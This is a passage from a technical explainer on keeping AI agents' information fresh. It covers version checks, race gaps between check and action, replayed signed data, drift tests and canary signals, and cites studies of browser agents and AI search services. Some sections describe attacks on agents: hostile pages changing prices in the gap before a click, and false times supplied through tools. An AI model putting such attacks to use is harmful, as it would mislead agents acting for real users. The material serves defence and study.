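A new version number shows that something changed, but the change may not matter to the agent's action. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often version checks block actions unnecessarily. They tested 16 operations on computer infrastructure, such as deleting a file or granting access, and changed the database just before each write. Some changes made the operation unsafe, while others, such as an update to an audit field, were harmless. They compared three rules for blocking a write.

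| Block the write if | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked a write | Writes completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything in the system has changed | 0 | 100% | 29.0% |
| the record the agent read has changed | 0 | 80% | 38.1% |
| a listed safety condition no longer holds | 0 | 0% | 74.4% |

Most of the harmless changes in the test touched the record the agent had read, so the 80% doesn't predict the rate in an ordinary database. Checking safety conditions did best, but it works only for conditions that someone has listed. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their list didn't cover, and the check missed all five. The café's operator could make an order depend on free delivery. The check would then catch the new threshold and ignore a change to the supplier's phone number, but it would miss a new cancellation fee unless the operator had listed a condition for that too.

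The test also showed that the harness, not the model, should keep track of the version number. When the model had to write out the version it had seen, 4.9% of all decisions led to unsafe writes, mainly because some models wrote the wrong number. Phi-4-mini, a small model, did so in 43.7% of its proposals, and if the wrong number matched the new version, the write went through. When the harness stored the number, there were no unsafe writes. The larger models in the study may well copy numbers more reliably, but the harness can do it with no risk of a copying error.

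Version checks also miss agents that never write anything. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes an agent that filed a support ticket and then revised it. A second agent read the first version and passed the matter on without changing anything in the database, so the version check never ran. The same would happen if the café agent told the manager that delivery was free and the manager then placed the order by phone.

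Some writes also succeed regardless of the existing value. *CoAgent* (2026) calls these blind writes and distinguishes them from writes that build on that value. Without a version check, if the café agent sets a standing order to 20 cases, it overwrites whatever quantity the manager entered that morning.

### Between the check and the action

An agent can check a fact, find it correct, and still act on it after it has changed. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. Zheng and colleagues tested a program that checked the record and then wrote to it in a separate step. When the record changed between the two steps, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. The conditional writes were safe because the database checked and wrote in one indivisible step.

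Agents leave particularly long gaps between checking something and acting on it, because a language model has to read each result and decide what to do next. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench from simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks to find out how common the flaw is. They kept the 66 tasks that needed at least two tool calls and examined the correct sequence of calls for each by hand. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read remaining unchanged.

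Lilienthal and Hong then tried three defences with GPT-4o as the agent:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage separate checks and actions. The number of flawed plans fell only from 55 to 53, probably because the requests were so explicit that they left the agent little choice of tools.
- **Monitoring the sequence of calls** for pairs that a language model had labelled as risky. This caught 25% of the flawed reference sequences and 14% of the flawed plans that the agent itself made. The labels came from descriptions of the tools alone, without the user's request, which often determines whether a pair is risky.
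- **Fusing two risky calls into one tool**, so that the model doesn't have to think between them. This cut the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a flaw fell from 12% to 8% (about eight runs in 66 to about five). These figures count exploitable gaps and don't measure how often a real change would happen during one. The model is also old, and a newer one might plan differently, but it would still take time to run between calls.

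*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten open-source browser agents handle changing web pages, using nine constructed pages and five real websites. In one case, the agent was told to buy a plane ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 when the agent looked and $700 by the time it clicked. All ten agents bought the ticket. Three of them coped with pop-ups and shifting layouts because they identified buttons by the page's code instead of by screen position, but this didn't help with the ticket because the button stayed the same and only the price changed.

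Jiang and colleagues' defence monitors the page while the model is choosing an action. Two standard browser functions record changes to the page's text and structure and to the size of its elements. Just before the agent acts, the software checks these records. If they contain any changes, it cancels the action and alerts the user. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

They added the defence to one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, counting a case as a failure if any of its ten runs went wrong. All 14 cases failed without the defence, and a warning in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no difference. None failed with the defence, which added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

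About 0.13 seconds still pass between the last check of the records and the click. Suppose the model's thinking time is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 15 seconds, and the operator of a hostile website chooses when to change the page. The change then has at most a 2.6% chance (0.13 / 5) of falling in that gap. In the researchers' tests, the attack succeeded in two of 1,000 attempts when the page changed at a fixed moment and three of 1,000 when it changed at a random one. That is a small risk for one purchase, but on a website that thousands of agents visit, the attack would still succeed against a few of them.

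This defence is effectively a version check on a web page, and like other version checks, it can stop the agent over a harmless change. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a refreshed advertisement may do this, but they didn't measure how often it happens on ordinary sites. The defence also detects only changes that reach the page, so it would miss a fare increase on the airline's server while the open page still shows 500 dollars. The researchers propose a browser function that carries out an action only if a stated condition still holds. This would close the 0.13-second gap, but it would still miss the fare increase.

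### Old data with a valid signature

Someone who controls the channel can send the agent an old version of a file and withhold the new one. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) call this a freeze attack in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*. An attacker who replays last month's response to a computer checking for updates can keep it from learning that a security fix exists, which leaves more time to exploit the flaw. A digital signature doesn't prevent this attack, because it shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, and both remain true when the file is out of date.

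Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework, or TUF, partly to expose such attacks. The publisher signs a small timestamp file again and again, each time with a new expiry date not far ahead. The file identifies the latest list of what is available. A computer that looks for updates goes through these steps:

1. It notes the current time and uses it for every expiry check in this round, so that a file can't expire halfway through.
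2. It brings its list of trusted keys up to date and checks that the list hasn't expired.
3. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature.
4. It rejects the file if its version number is lower than the last one it accepted, since someone may be trying to take it back to an older state.
5. It rejects the file if the expiry date has passed, and reports a possible freeze attack.
6. It checks the remaining lists, and finally the update itself, against the fingerprints and version numbers in the files it has already accepted.

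An attacker can still block updates completely, but the old timestamp file soon expires, and the computer can then detect that something is wrong. A replay can therefore go unnoticed for no longer than the expiry period. That period can't be arbitrarily short. Samuel and colleagues point out that if the servers that distribute the files copy them once a day, the timestamp file has to last at least one to two days.

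Frequent signing also has to be automatic, so the signing key must be kept on a machine with a network connection, where it is easier to steal. TUF limits the damage by using that key only to sign timestamps. A thief who has only the timestamp key can prolong a freeze until one of the other signed files expires, but can't make a computer install false software. The list of trusted keys usually has the longest lifetime, and Samuel and colleagues consider several years reasonable for some projects. An attacker who withholds a new key list can keep a computer trusting old keys until its current list expires.

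The same method would stop the supplier's comparison service from passing off a rival's old price as current. Suppose the rival signs a new price list every morning that expires after 24 hours, and the café agent requires the signed list. The service could still send last week's list, which has a valid signature and a price of 42 dollars for a case of cups, but the agent would see that it expired days ago. The café can't set this up alone, because the rival has to sign its prices and the agent has to know the rival's key.

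### Recent stamps on wrong values

None of these methods checks whether a value was correct when it was stamped. After 60 days of unrecorded cup losses, the café agent's latest stock record is only a few hours old, has the latest version number, and every heartbeat has arrived on time, but the stock figure is 30 cases too high. Age checks miss this kind of gradual error because each update renews the stamp and carries the error forward.

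Someone who chooses the agent's inputs can also get old data past these checks. If the comparison service signs its own prices, it can put a new signature on the rival's old price every morning. It can also delay each true price by slightly less than the maximum age the agent accepts, much as an attacker on a blockchain can slow the delivery of new blocks without cutting a victim off. A shorter limit reduces the possible delay but can't eliminate it.

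Anyone who controls an agent's clock can defeat expiry checks. If the clock is set to last Monday, the agent will treat last Monday's price list as current. Samuel and colleagues warned that attackers who can change a computer's time may be able to carry out freeze attacks despite TUF. Uptane, which adapts TUF for the computers in vehicles, therefore requires each computer to have a secure source of time, and to have a fairly recent time as soon as it is switched on.

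Language-model agents are exposed to this attack through their tools. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agent security with operating-system security, reports a test in which an agent wasn't fooled by a false date in a note but accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. An agent that can't run commands on its computer may have no second clock to check against. The paper's remedy, taken from operating systems, is a clock that only moves forward and that the agent's own programs can't set, plus a way to verify time received over the network.

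Another option is to avoid clock time where possible. *AEP* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, measures freshness with a logical clock. This is a counter that goes up with each event and catches up whenever a message arrives with a higher count. The protocol uses ordinary time only to time out network requests. Changing a computer's date doesn't affect the counter. But the counter measures activity within the protocol, so it may hardly move over a quiet weekend even if a supplier changes all its prices.

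## Statistical drift tests on the agent's inputs

A drift test is a statistical test of whether recent inputs come from a different distribution than past ones, where a distribution is how often each value occurs. It checks the content of inputs, which timestamps and version numbers don't cover. If the prices an agent reads used to cluster around 40 dollars and now cluster around 42, something has changed, even if every timestamp is in order. The operator doesn't need to know any of the correct values, so a drift test can run on almost everything an agent reads.

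### From inputs to an alarm

To set up a drift test for the café agent, the operator has to choose four things.

1. **A baseline**, the past data with which the test compares new data. It should come from a period when the inputs were sound, and it should include their ordinary variation. With a baseline from December, normal January trade could set off an alarm. A baseline that moves forward with the data can absorb a slow trend.
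2. **A way to turn inputs into numbers.** Prices are numbers already. The operator can sort supplier emails into categories, such as offers, delays and changes of terms, and count them. Longer texts can become embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model calculates so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. **A statistic**, a single number that measures how far the recent data are from the baseline.
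4. **A threshold** above which the statistic raises an alarm. One common method, the permutation test, mixes the old and new readings, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split produces a difference as large as the real one. That share is the p-value. Many tests raise an alarm when it falls below 5%.

The second choice determines what the test can detect. The embedding of a supplier's terms page may move a long way if the supplier rewrites the page in a friendlier tone, but hardly at all if the supplier only changes "20 cases" to "50 cases". For a rule like this, the operator would do better to extract the number and test that.

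### Comparing two batches of data

A two-sample test compares one batch of old readings with one batch of new ones. For a single number such as a price, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible price z, it compares the share of old prices at or below z with the share of new prices at or below z, and takes the largest gap:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose 90% of the old prices were 41 dollars or less, but only 30% of the new ones are. The gap at 41 dollars is 0.6. With 50 independent readings in each batch, a gap above about 0.27 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm.

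The Bonferroni correction limits false alarms across many products by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With AutoVend's 1,372 products, a p-value would have to fall below about 0.004% to signal drift.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, tests many numbers together, which suits embeddings. It needs a function k that is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The statistic is

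MMD² = average k within the old batch + average k within the new batch − 2 × average k between the batches

If pairs of old texts have an average similarity of 0.8, pairs of new texts 0.7, and pairs with one of each 0.6, the result is 0.8 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.3. If both batches came from the same distribution, the result would be close to zero. A permutation test then checks whether 0.3 is larger than chance would produce.

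A third method trains a classifier on half of the data to tell old inputs from new ones, then tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and it has about a 3% chance of getting 60 or more out of 100 right. The inputs it most confidently labels as new give the operator a first idea of what changed.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these methods on two collections of small images. They altered the new images in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing most images of one category. The table gives the percentage of altered batches that each method detected at the 5% significance level.

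| New images | Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on an existing classifier's outputs | MMD on compressed images | Classifier trained to tell old from new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 20 | 1 |
| 100 | 47 | 43 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 61 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 79 | not run | 67 |

The simple Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests did at least as well as MMD in most cases, even with the Bonferroni correction. The size of the change mattered more than the choice between them. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large changes and 14% of small ones. With 10,000 images, the rate for small changes rose only to 54%. An agent that looks up 30 prices a day would need over a month to collect 1,000 readings, and would act on those readings in the meantime.

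Real data show the same dependence on sample size. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario, taken between 2016 and 2020. They applied MMD to image features combined with the outputs of a classifier for 14 conditions. The test compared samples of 500 images from different months and detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay. The classifier's overall accuracy measure hardly changed, so an operator watching only that measure would have missed the new disease.

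Kore and colleagues also simulated changes by adding extra patients of one kind to the new batch. With 500 images in each batch, the test missed every increase in male patients they tried, up to 50%. With 4,000 images, it detected the increase at 40%. It detected an increase in young adults at 5%, but an increase in patients over 65 only at 30%. Kore and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. A test that detects one kind of change may therefore miss another of the same size.

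### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

Two-sample tests work on finished batches, but an agent's inputs keep arriving. Running a test at the 5% significance level on fresh data every day would raise a false alarm every 20 days on average. Waiting for a larger batch delays the alarm. A sequential test instead updates its test statistic with every reading and uses a threshold that accounts for continuous checking.

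The best-known sequential test is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It needs two distributions, f₀ for readings before the change and f₁ for readings after it. Each reading x contributes the evidence

ℓ(x) = log(f₁(x) / f₀(x))

which is positive if the reading is more likely after the change and negative if it is more likely before. (All logarithms here are natural ones.) The score W starts at zero, and the test updates it by

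Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ))

Because the score can't fall below zero, a long quiet period doesn't build up a reserve of evidence against a later change.

Suppose a supplier quotes a new price for a case of cups every day. Because of discounts, the quotes vary, and they are normally distributed with a mean of 40 dollars and a standard deviation of 1 dollar. The operator wants to detect a jump to an average of 42 dollars. For these two distributions, the evidence from a quote of x dollars is ℓ(x) = 2(x − 41), so a quote above 41 dollars raises the score and one below 41 lowers it. The alarm threshold is 6.9. In this run, the average price jumps on day 6.

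| Day | Quote in dollars | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.3 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 39.2 | −3.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 41.4 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 40.1 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 39.6 | −2.8 | 0 |
| 6 | 42.5 | +3.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 41.3 | +0.6 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 42.2 | +2.4 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 42.0 | +2.0 | 8.0 (alarm) |

The high quote on day 3 adds a little evidence of a change, which the quote on day 4 cancels. After the jump, four quotes are enough to detect it, although the one on day 7 could easily have come from the old distribution. To keep false alarms down to one in 1,000 days, a rule that tested each quote alone could raise an alarm only above $43.09, and it would take about seven days on average to detect the jump.

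### The logarithm of the false-alarm time

The threshold of 6.9 is the logarithm of 1,000. Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, restate the classical result. If the operator wants a mean time to false alarm of at least γ readings, a threshold of log γ guarantees it, and for large γ

mean detection delay ≈ log γ / D(f₁ ‖ f₀)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(f₁(x) / f₀(x)) over readings from the new distribution. After the change, the score therefore climbs by about D per reading and reaches log γ after about log γ / D readings. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero and the score never climbs.

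For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and averages that differ by d, the divergence is d² / (2σ²). In the price example this is 2² / 2 = 2, so the expected delay is 6.9 / 2, or about three and a half days. Reducing false alarms from one in a thousand days to one in a million only doubles the delay, to about seven days.

The size of the change affects the delay much more. A rise of 50 cents has a divergence of 0.125, and a CUSUM test designed for that rise would take about 55 days to detect it. A change a quarter the size takes 16 times as long to detect. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), reports that no test with equally rare false alarms can have a worst-case delay shorter than log γ / D in the limit of large γ. The result assumes that readings are independent.

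CUSUM also requires a good guess at the size of the change. If the test is designed for a two-dollar rise, a 50-cent rise brings the average quote only to 40.50, below the break-even point of 41. The score then falls by 1 a day on average, and any alarm would be mostly due to chance. Romano, Eckley and colleagues warn in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (2021) that the test can have almost no power to detect changes less than half the assumed size. Their method, FOCuS, runs CUSUM for every possible size of change at once by storing the scores as a short list of curves. It can process a million readings in less than a second on an ordinary computer. FOCuS removes the need to guess, but small changes still take a long time to detect.

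### Tests that assume less

Basic CUSUM requires the input distributions before and after a change, but an operator rarely knows what the next change will look like. Several other tests require less information.

ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, watches the average of readings between 0 and 1 and chooses its own baseline. It keeps a window of recent readings and tries many ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit ε, ADWIN raises an alarm and discards the older part. For n readings in total, n₀ of them old and n₁ new,

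ε = √( ln(4n / δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

and δ is the allowed chance of a false cut at each step. While nothing changes, the window grows and smaller differences become detectable. After a change, it shrinks to the recent readings.

Suppose the café agent records whether each product it looks up is out of stock, and δ is 1%. A rise in the out-of-stock share from 5% to 25% doesn't trigger an alarm with 100 lookups on each side of the cut, where the limit is 0.34, but it does with 1,000 on each side, where the limit is 0.12. Because the 1% applies to each step, false alarms can still add up in an agent that runs for months.

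Other tests control false alarms over a whole run by treating testing as a series of bets. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes this approach. One version, the conformal martingale, needs no model of the data. It tests whether the readings are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

1. Give each new reading a strangeness score, for example its distance from the typical price.
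2. Calculate the share of readings so far that are at least as strange, breaking ties at random. If the readings are exchangeable, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Bet on a low share. Starting with 1 dollar, for example, multiply the money by 1.5 if the share is below one half and by 0.5 otherwise.
4. Raise an alarm when the money reaches 100 dollars.

The bet is fair while nothing changes, so a gambler who starts with 1 dollar has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars, however long the test runs. If the gambler still has 1 dollar when a change happens, and every reading after it lands in the stranger half, the gambler reaches 100 dollars in 12 readings. But if the change comes late, the gambler will probably have lost nearly everything by then, and 12 winning bets won't recover it. The new readings also join the comparison set, so similar readings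 gradually stop counting as strange.

E-detectors deal with the lost money by starting a new gambler every day. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define an e-detector as a running total M that satisfies

E[M at the time of stopping] ≤ E[time of stopping]

for every rule for when to stop, as long as nothing has changed. The total fortune of the gamblers has this property. Each brings 1 dollar and plays a game that isn't in their favour, so after n days they can't expect to hold more than n dollars between them. The false-alarm guarantee follows in one step. If the test stops when the total reaches 1,000, the left side is at least 1,000, and so the mean time to false alarm is at least 1,000 days.

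Setting the bets takes very little knowledge of the data. If quotes can't go below 36 dollars, each gambler can multiply their money by 1 + (x − 40)/4 every day, where x is that day's quote. As long as the average quote is 40 dollars or less, the gamblers don't make money on average, whatever the shape of the distribution. If quotes jump to a steady 42 dollars, the multiplier becomes 1.5, and the gamblers who start after the jump together hold more than 1,000 dollars by the fifteenth day. CUSUM would be faster, taking about three and a half days, because it uses the exact distributions.

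Shin and colleagues tried the method on the score differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, over eight seasons. They assumed only that no difference would exceed 80 points, and looked for a change from an average of −1 or less to one above +1. The test, set to run at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm, raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. This limit on false alarms holds even when games aren't independent.

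In this example, the operator still has to state the direction of the change in advance. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, July 2026) removes that requirement. Its test considers every distribution that could have produced all the data without a change, and uses the smallest of the gamblers' totals against them. It raises an alarm only when no single distribution fits both the early and the late readings. With a threshold of A, the chance of a false alarm in the first m readings is at most m/A, so a threshold of 10,000 keeps it to at most 1% over the first 100 readings.

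### Tests on language agents

A price that a language agent polls every hour is usually the same as it was an hour ago, so 50 polls may contain only two or three different prices. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that treats them as 50 independent readings will raise far too many alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing instead for a change in how each interaction depends on the ones before it. It also points out that drift can start in the prompts, the model, the retrieval system or the tools. For example, if the café's manager asks the agent to plan a wedding reception, the pages it reads will change completely while suppliers' prices stay the same.

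The largest test on a deployed agent examines what users ask for. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Microsoft runs on an agentic chat product with hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules prevent Microsoft's engineers from reading the requests, so a language model inside the protected environment labels each one along 17 dimensions, such as intent, tone and type of output. Ordinary software records four more, including length and language. Only these labels leave the environment.

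For each dimension, Levit and colleagues compare two sets of requests by the Jensen-Shannon distance. It averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each set from a half-and-half mixture of the two, then scales the square root of the result to lie between 0 and 1. To make the distance easier to interpret, they shuffle the category frequencies of one set 50,000 times and calculate

alignment = 1 − (actual distance / average distance after shuffling)

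with a minimum of zero. An actual distance of 0.3 and a shuffled average of 0.6 would give an alignment of 0.5. The overall score is a weighted average that counts important dimensions more and overlapping ones less.

Levit and colleagues compared a week of real requests from April 2026 with the hand-written collection engineers had been using to test Excel file creation. The alignment score was 0.284, while a synthetic collection generated from the current label frequencies scored 0.917. The agent's accuracy rating was 4.29 out of 5 on the old collection and 3.71 on the new one, so the old tests had made the agent look better than it was. The comparison covered two sets of requests at a single point in time, and the alignment score has no stated false-alarm rate or detection delay. The score also measures what users want from the agent, so a wrong price in a tool's output would not change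 any of the 21 dimensions.

Tests on an agent's outputs can miss a change in its reasoning. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but has begun to approve them for different reasons. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on its decisions would not detect this. The paper proposes a drift test on embeddings of the agent's written reasoning. It acknowledges that written reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached a decision, so such a test could justify a review but couldn't show that the reasoning was sound.

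### Harmless changes and harmful ones

With enough data, a drift test will detect changes that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found one in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test images should come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training images lean slightly further to the right than those in the test images. This difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but it didn't harm the classifier.

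In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (October 2026), Badea, Rotaru and colleagues directly tested whether drift alarms indicate harm, using two chest X-ray classifiers. In each classifier, a network turns the image into 1,024 internal numbers, and a final layer turns those into predictions. They altered the internal numbers in ways that the final layer ignores, so every prediction stayed the same. MMD on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six of these trials, and MMD on the predictions raised none.

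They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The test on internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on predictions in 52%. In a follow-up with two other networks, however, Badea and colleagues changed the predictions on purpose, and the test on predictions detected all four of the larger changes while the test on internal numbers detected none. The test on internal numbers also compressed the 1,024 numbers to 64, and when the researchers made a change that the compression discarded, it missed all six cases.

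No test was best at predicting every kind of harm. The average movement in the predicted probabilities estimated the loss in their accuracy with about half the error of a simple average guess. For two measures of how well the classifier separates sick from healthy patients, however, its error was 63% and 74% larger than that of the guess. An operator therefore needs to decide what counts as harm before choosing a test.

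A harmful-shift test raises an alarm only when performance gets worse. If correct answers arrive later, the test can monitor the error rate. Badea and colleagues cite such a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas. For the café, the error could be the difference between the invoice and the cost the agent expected. The new delivery charge would raise this error, while a new logo on the supplier's site wouldn't. However, the operator would have to send the detector a copy of each invoice.

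Correct answers are often slow or expensive to get, so Rabanser and colleagues suggest having people label only the inputs that look most unlike the old data. Amoukou and colleagues instead train a second model to predict the first model's errors, and monitor the share of cases where it predicts a large one. This method needs good error predictions. When Badea and colleagues built a simplified version, its predictions explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors, too little to test the method fairly.

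*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from another language model. In one experiment, a small language model answered benchmark questions, and from step 200 some of the questions were too hard for it. Adding the machine labels considerably shortened the average time to an alarm, and more accurate machine labels shortened it further. An agent's operator would still need the human labels, because the labelling model may have the same outdated information as the agent.

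An alarm also has to trigger a response. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a review that rates medical agents on several safeguards, gives full marks for drift only to systems that respond to it, for instance by retraining the model, adapting the prompt or installing an updated model. For stale beliefs, the natural response is to re-check the affected records.

### When the inputs change too little

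All of these tests look for a change in the inputs, and a frozen feed shows none. If the café's price table is stuck, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test comparing today's copy with last week's finds a largest gap of zero between the two distributions. If the frozen quote is 40 dollars, each reading would lower the CUSUM score by 2, so the score stays at its floor of zero while the supplier's real price climbs. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the tables before and after the real price change is zero, so the expected detection delay is infinite. The harm-based test on invoices would still work, since invoices reach the café by a different route.

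A two-sample test can sometimes detect a frozen feed, although it isn't designed to. If a reading normally varies from day to day, a batch of 50 identical readings has an unusual distribution, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test will probably detect it. A test designed for frozen feeds is faster. It calculates how likely a working feed would be to repeat the same reading for this long.

Suppose a price normally changes at 20% of polls. The chance that it stays the same at any one poll is 80%, and if polls are independent, the chance that it stays the same at 20 polls in a row is

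0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2%

This stuck-value test is a special case of CUSUM. Under the old distribution, the value changes at 20% of polls, and under the new one it never changes. Each identical poll adds log(1 / 0.8), or 0.223, to the score. A single change proves that the feed isn't stuck, so it resets the score to zero. With the earlier threshold of 6.9, the alarm comes after 31 identical polls.

As with the timers for silent feeds, false alarms can be frequent even when any one run is unlikely to cause one. With hourly polls, raising an alarm after 20 identical results in a row would give a false alarm every 18 days on average. Waiting for 40 would reduce this to less than one every four years, but would delay a true alarm by 20 hours.

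The 20% figure has to come from a period when the feed was known to work, and the polling has to match how often the source updates. If the nightly job writes one table a day, hourly polling produces 23 uninformative repeats a day, so the test should count only one poll per table.

The test is useless for facts that rarely change, such as the supplier's delivery rule. At one change in 1,000 days and one poll a day, a run of identical answers would have to last more than 12 years before its probability fell to 1%. Pooling many values helps if they come through the same channel. If 200 prices each change at 1% of polls, independently, there is a 13% chance that none changes at a given poll and about a 0.2% chance that none changes at three polls in a row. The operator could then detect a frozen price table within days, and would have reason to distrust the delivery rule too if the same job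 copies it. If the supplier changes all its prices together once a month, tracking 200 prices is little better than tracking one.

The test works best on noisy measurements. The camera in the café storeroom gives a slightly different estimate every evening, even when nobody has touched the stock. If two evenings in a row give exactly the same figure one time in ten, three repeats in a row would happen by chance one time in 1,000. Rounding or smoothing the readings before storing them would remove this evidence.

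A feed can also be out of date without being stuck. If a fault makes the price tool return last month's tables in order, one each day, every price could be a month old, but the prices would still change about as often as they should and have the usual averages and spread. The feed would probably pass both the stuck-value test and the drift tests.

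## Canary signals whose correct reading is known

A canary signal is an item whose correct value the operator already knows, sent through the same channel as the real inputs. It can catch both a stuck price table and one that runs a month behind. Suppose the café's supplier lists a dummy product and changes its price every night to match the day of the year. On 9 June, the 160th day, the agent should read a price of $160. If it reads $157, the table is three days old.

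A single wrong reading from a canary is enough to show a problem, because the correct reading is known and nobody has to work out how unusual the wrong one is. The stuck-value test would take years to catch a frozen delivery rule. A dummy product in the same table, with an entry that changes daily, would reveal the freeze the next day, but only if the same job copies both the rule and the dummy product.

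The canary's value has to keep changing, because a dummy product that always costs 99 dollars would still read correctly from a frozen table. If the value changes every h hours and the agent reads it every c hours, a freeze shows up within h + c hours. For a table updated nightly and read hourly, that limit is 25 hours.

### Rising counters and planted pages

Some canaries need no help from the supplier. The number of the latest block in the Ethereum blockchain goes up by one about every 12 seconds, and anyone can look it up. If the agent's web tool returns a number that is 300 too low, the tool is working from a copy about an hour old. In general,

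age of the copy ≈ (true value now − value read) / growth per hour

An operator who logs the counter separately can date the agent's reading more exactly by looking up when the counter last had that value.

The operator can also plant a page or database record and change its content on a schedule. If the content is a random code instead of a number, a model can't produce the right answer without reading the page or record. The operator knows when each code was in use, so an outdated code shows how old the copy is.

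### How far behind AI search services are

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of canary on AI search services, which fetch web pages and answer questions about them. Between September and November 2026, they tested the services that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google sell to software developers. Many agents get their information about the web from services like these.

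The first test used eight public counters, including the Ethereum block number and the highest item number on the forum Hacker News. Researchers asked each service for the current values every 45 minutes for about three days, and recorded the true values themselves every five minutes.

For the second, they set up two websites of their own. Every test page contained codes calculated from a secret key, the page's identity, the code's position on the page and the version of the text. They asked a service for a code, changed the page, and asked again after a delay. They could tell from the server's log whether the service had fetched the page again, and from the code in the answer which version it had used.

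| Service | Typical lag behind public counters | When a change to a test page reached answers | Reports when it fetched a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | close to zero | no usable result | no |
| OpenAI | about 1 hour | from about 30 minutes | no |
| xAI | about 8 hours | after a day or more | no |
| Anthropic | about 11 hours | after a day or more | yes |

An agent that compares supplier prices through one of the slower services could therefore get yesterday's prices even from a fresh call. Some lags were also much longer than the typical figures. For most of the test, Anthropic's service read one counter, published by the US standards agency NIST, from a copy more than ten days old. OpenAI's answers for another counter fell up to about 40 hours behind. Google's answers were nearly always current when its fetch worked, but when the fetch failed, the model sometimes gave an old value,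 up to about 60 hours out of date.

Websites can use an instruction called Cache-Control to state how long others may reuse a copy of a page. Chen and colleagues tried 19 settings, including "no-store", which forbids storing the page at all. OpenAI's service reused its copy for about 30 minutes under every setting, and xAI's reused its copy throughout the 80-minute test. Anthropic's also ignored the instruction until mid-October, when it began fetching a new copy of the researchers' own "no-store" pages for every question. It still used an old copy of the NIST counter, which is also marked "no-store". Because a service's behavior can change like this in the middle of a study, operators have good reason to keep measuring instead of relying on earlier figures.

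In about 60% of follow-up questions, the server's log recorded OpenAI's service downloading the changed page, but the service still answered with the old code. Those answers used about a third less input text, as if the model had never received the new page. Chen and colleagues suggest that the service answers from its stored copy while the download refreshes that copy for the next question, but they couldn't see inside the service to confirm this. An operator who looked only at the server's log would have wrongly concluded that the agent was up to date.

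The services also stored failures. After the researchers repaired a page that had returned an error, Anthropic's service continued to return the error for as long as they kept requesting the page, up to about 11 hours. The café agent might similarly conclude that a supplier's site was down long after it had recovered.

A further test shows how hard it is to judge freshness without a known value. The researchers asked the services to quote a passage from 90 busy homepages, once at the normal address and once at an altered address that forces a new download. They counted a page as outdated if only the second answer matched the live page. For OpenAI, ten pages counted as outdated, but nine showed the reverse, where only the first answer matched. Old copies can't explain the reverse pattern, so most of the ten could also have been misquotations. The researchers could measure the age of the copies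 directly only for Anthropic's service, which reports when it fetched each page. For 65% of its answers the copy was more than an hour old, and for 7% more than a week old.

### A canary has to be treated like the real inputs

A canary reveals a fault only if the fault affects it. Several details of the search study show how an operator could plant a canary that always passes while the real inputs go stale.

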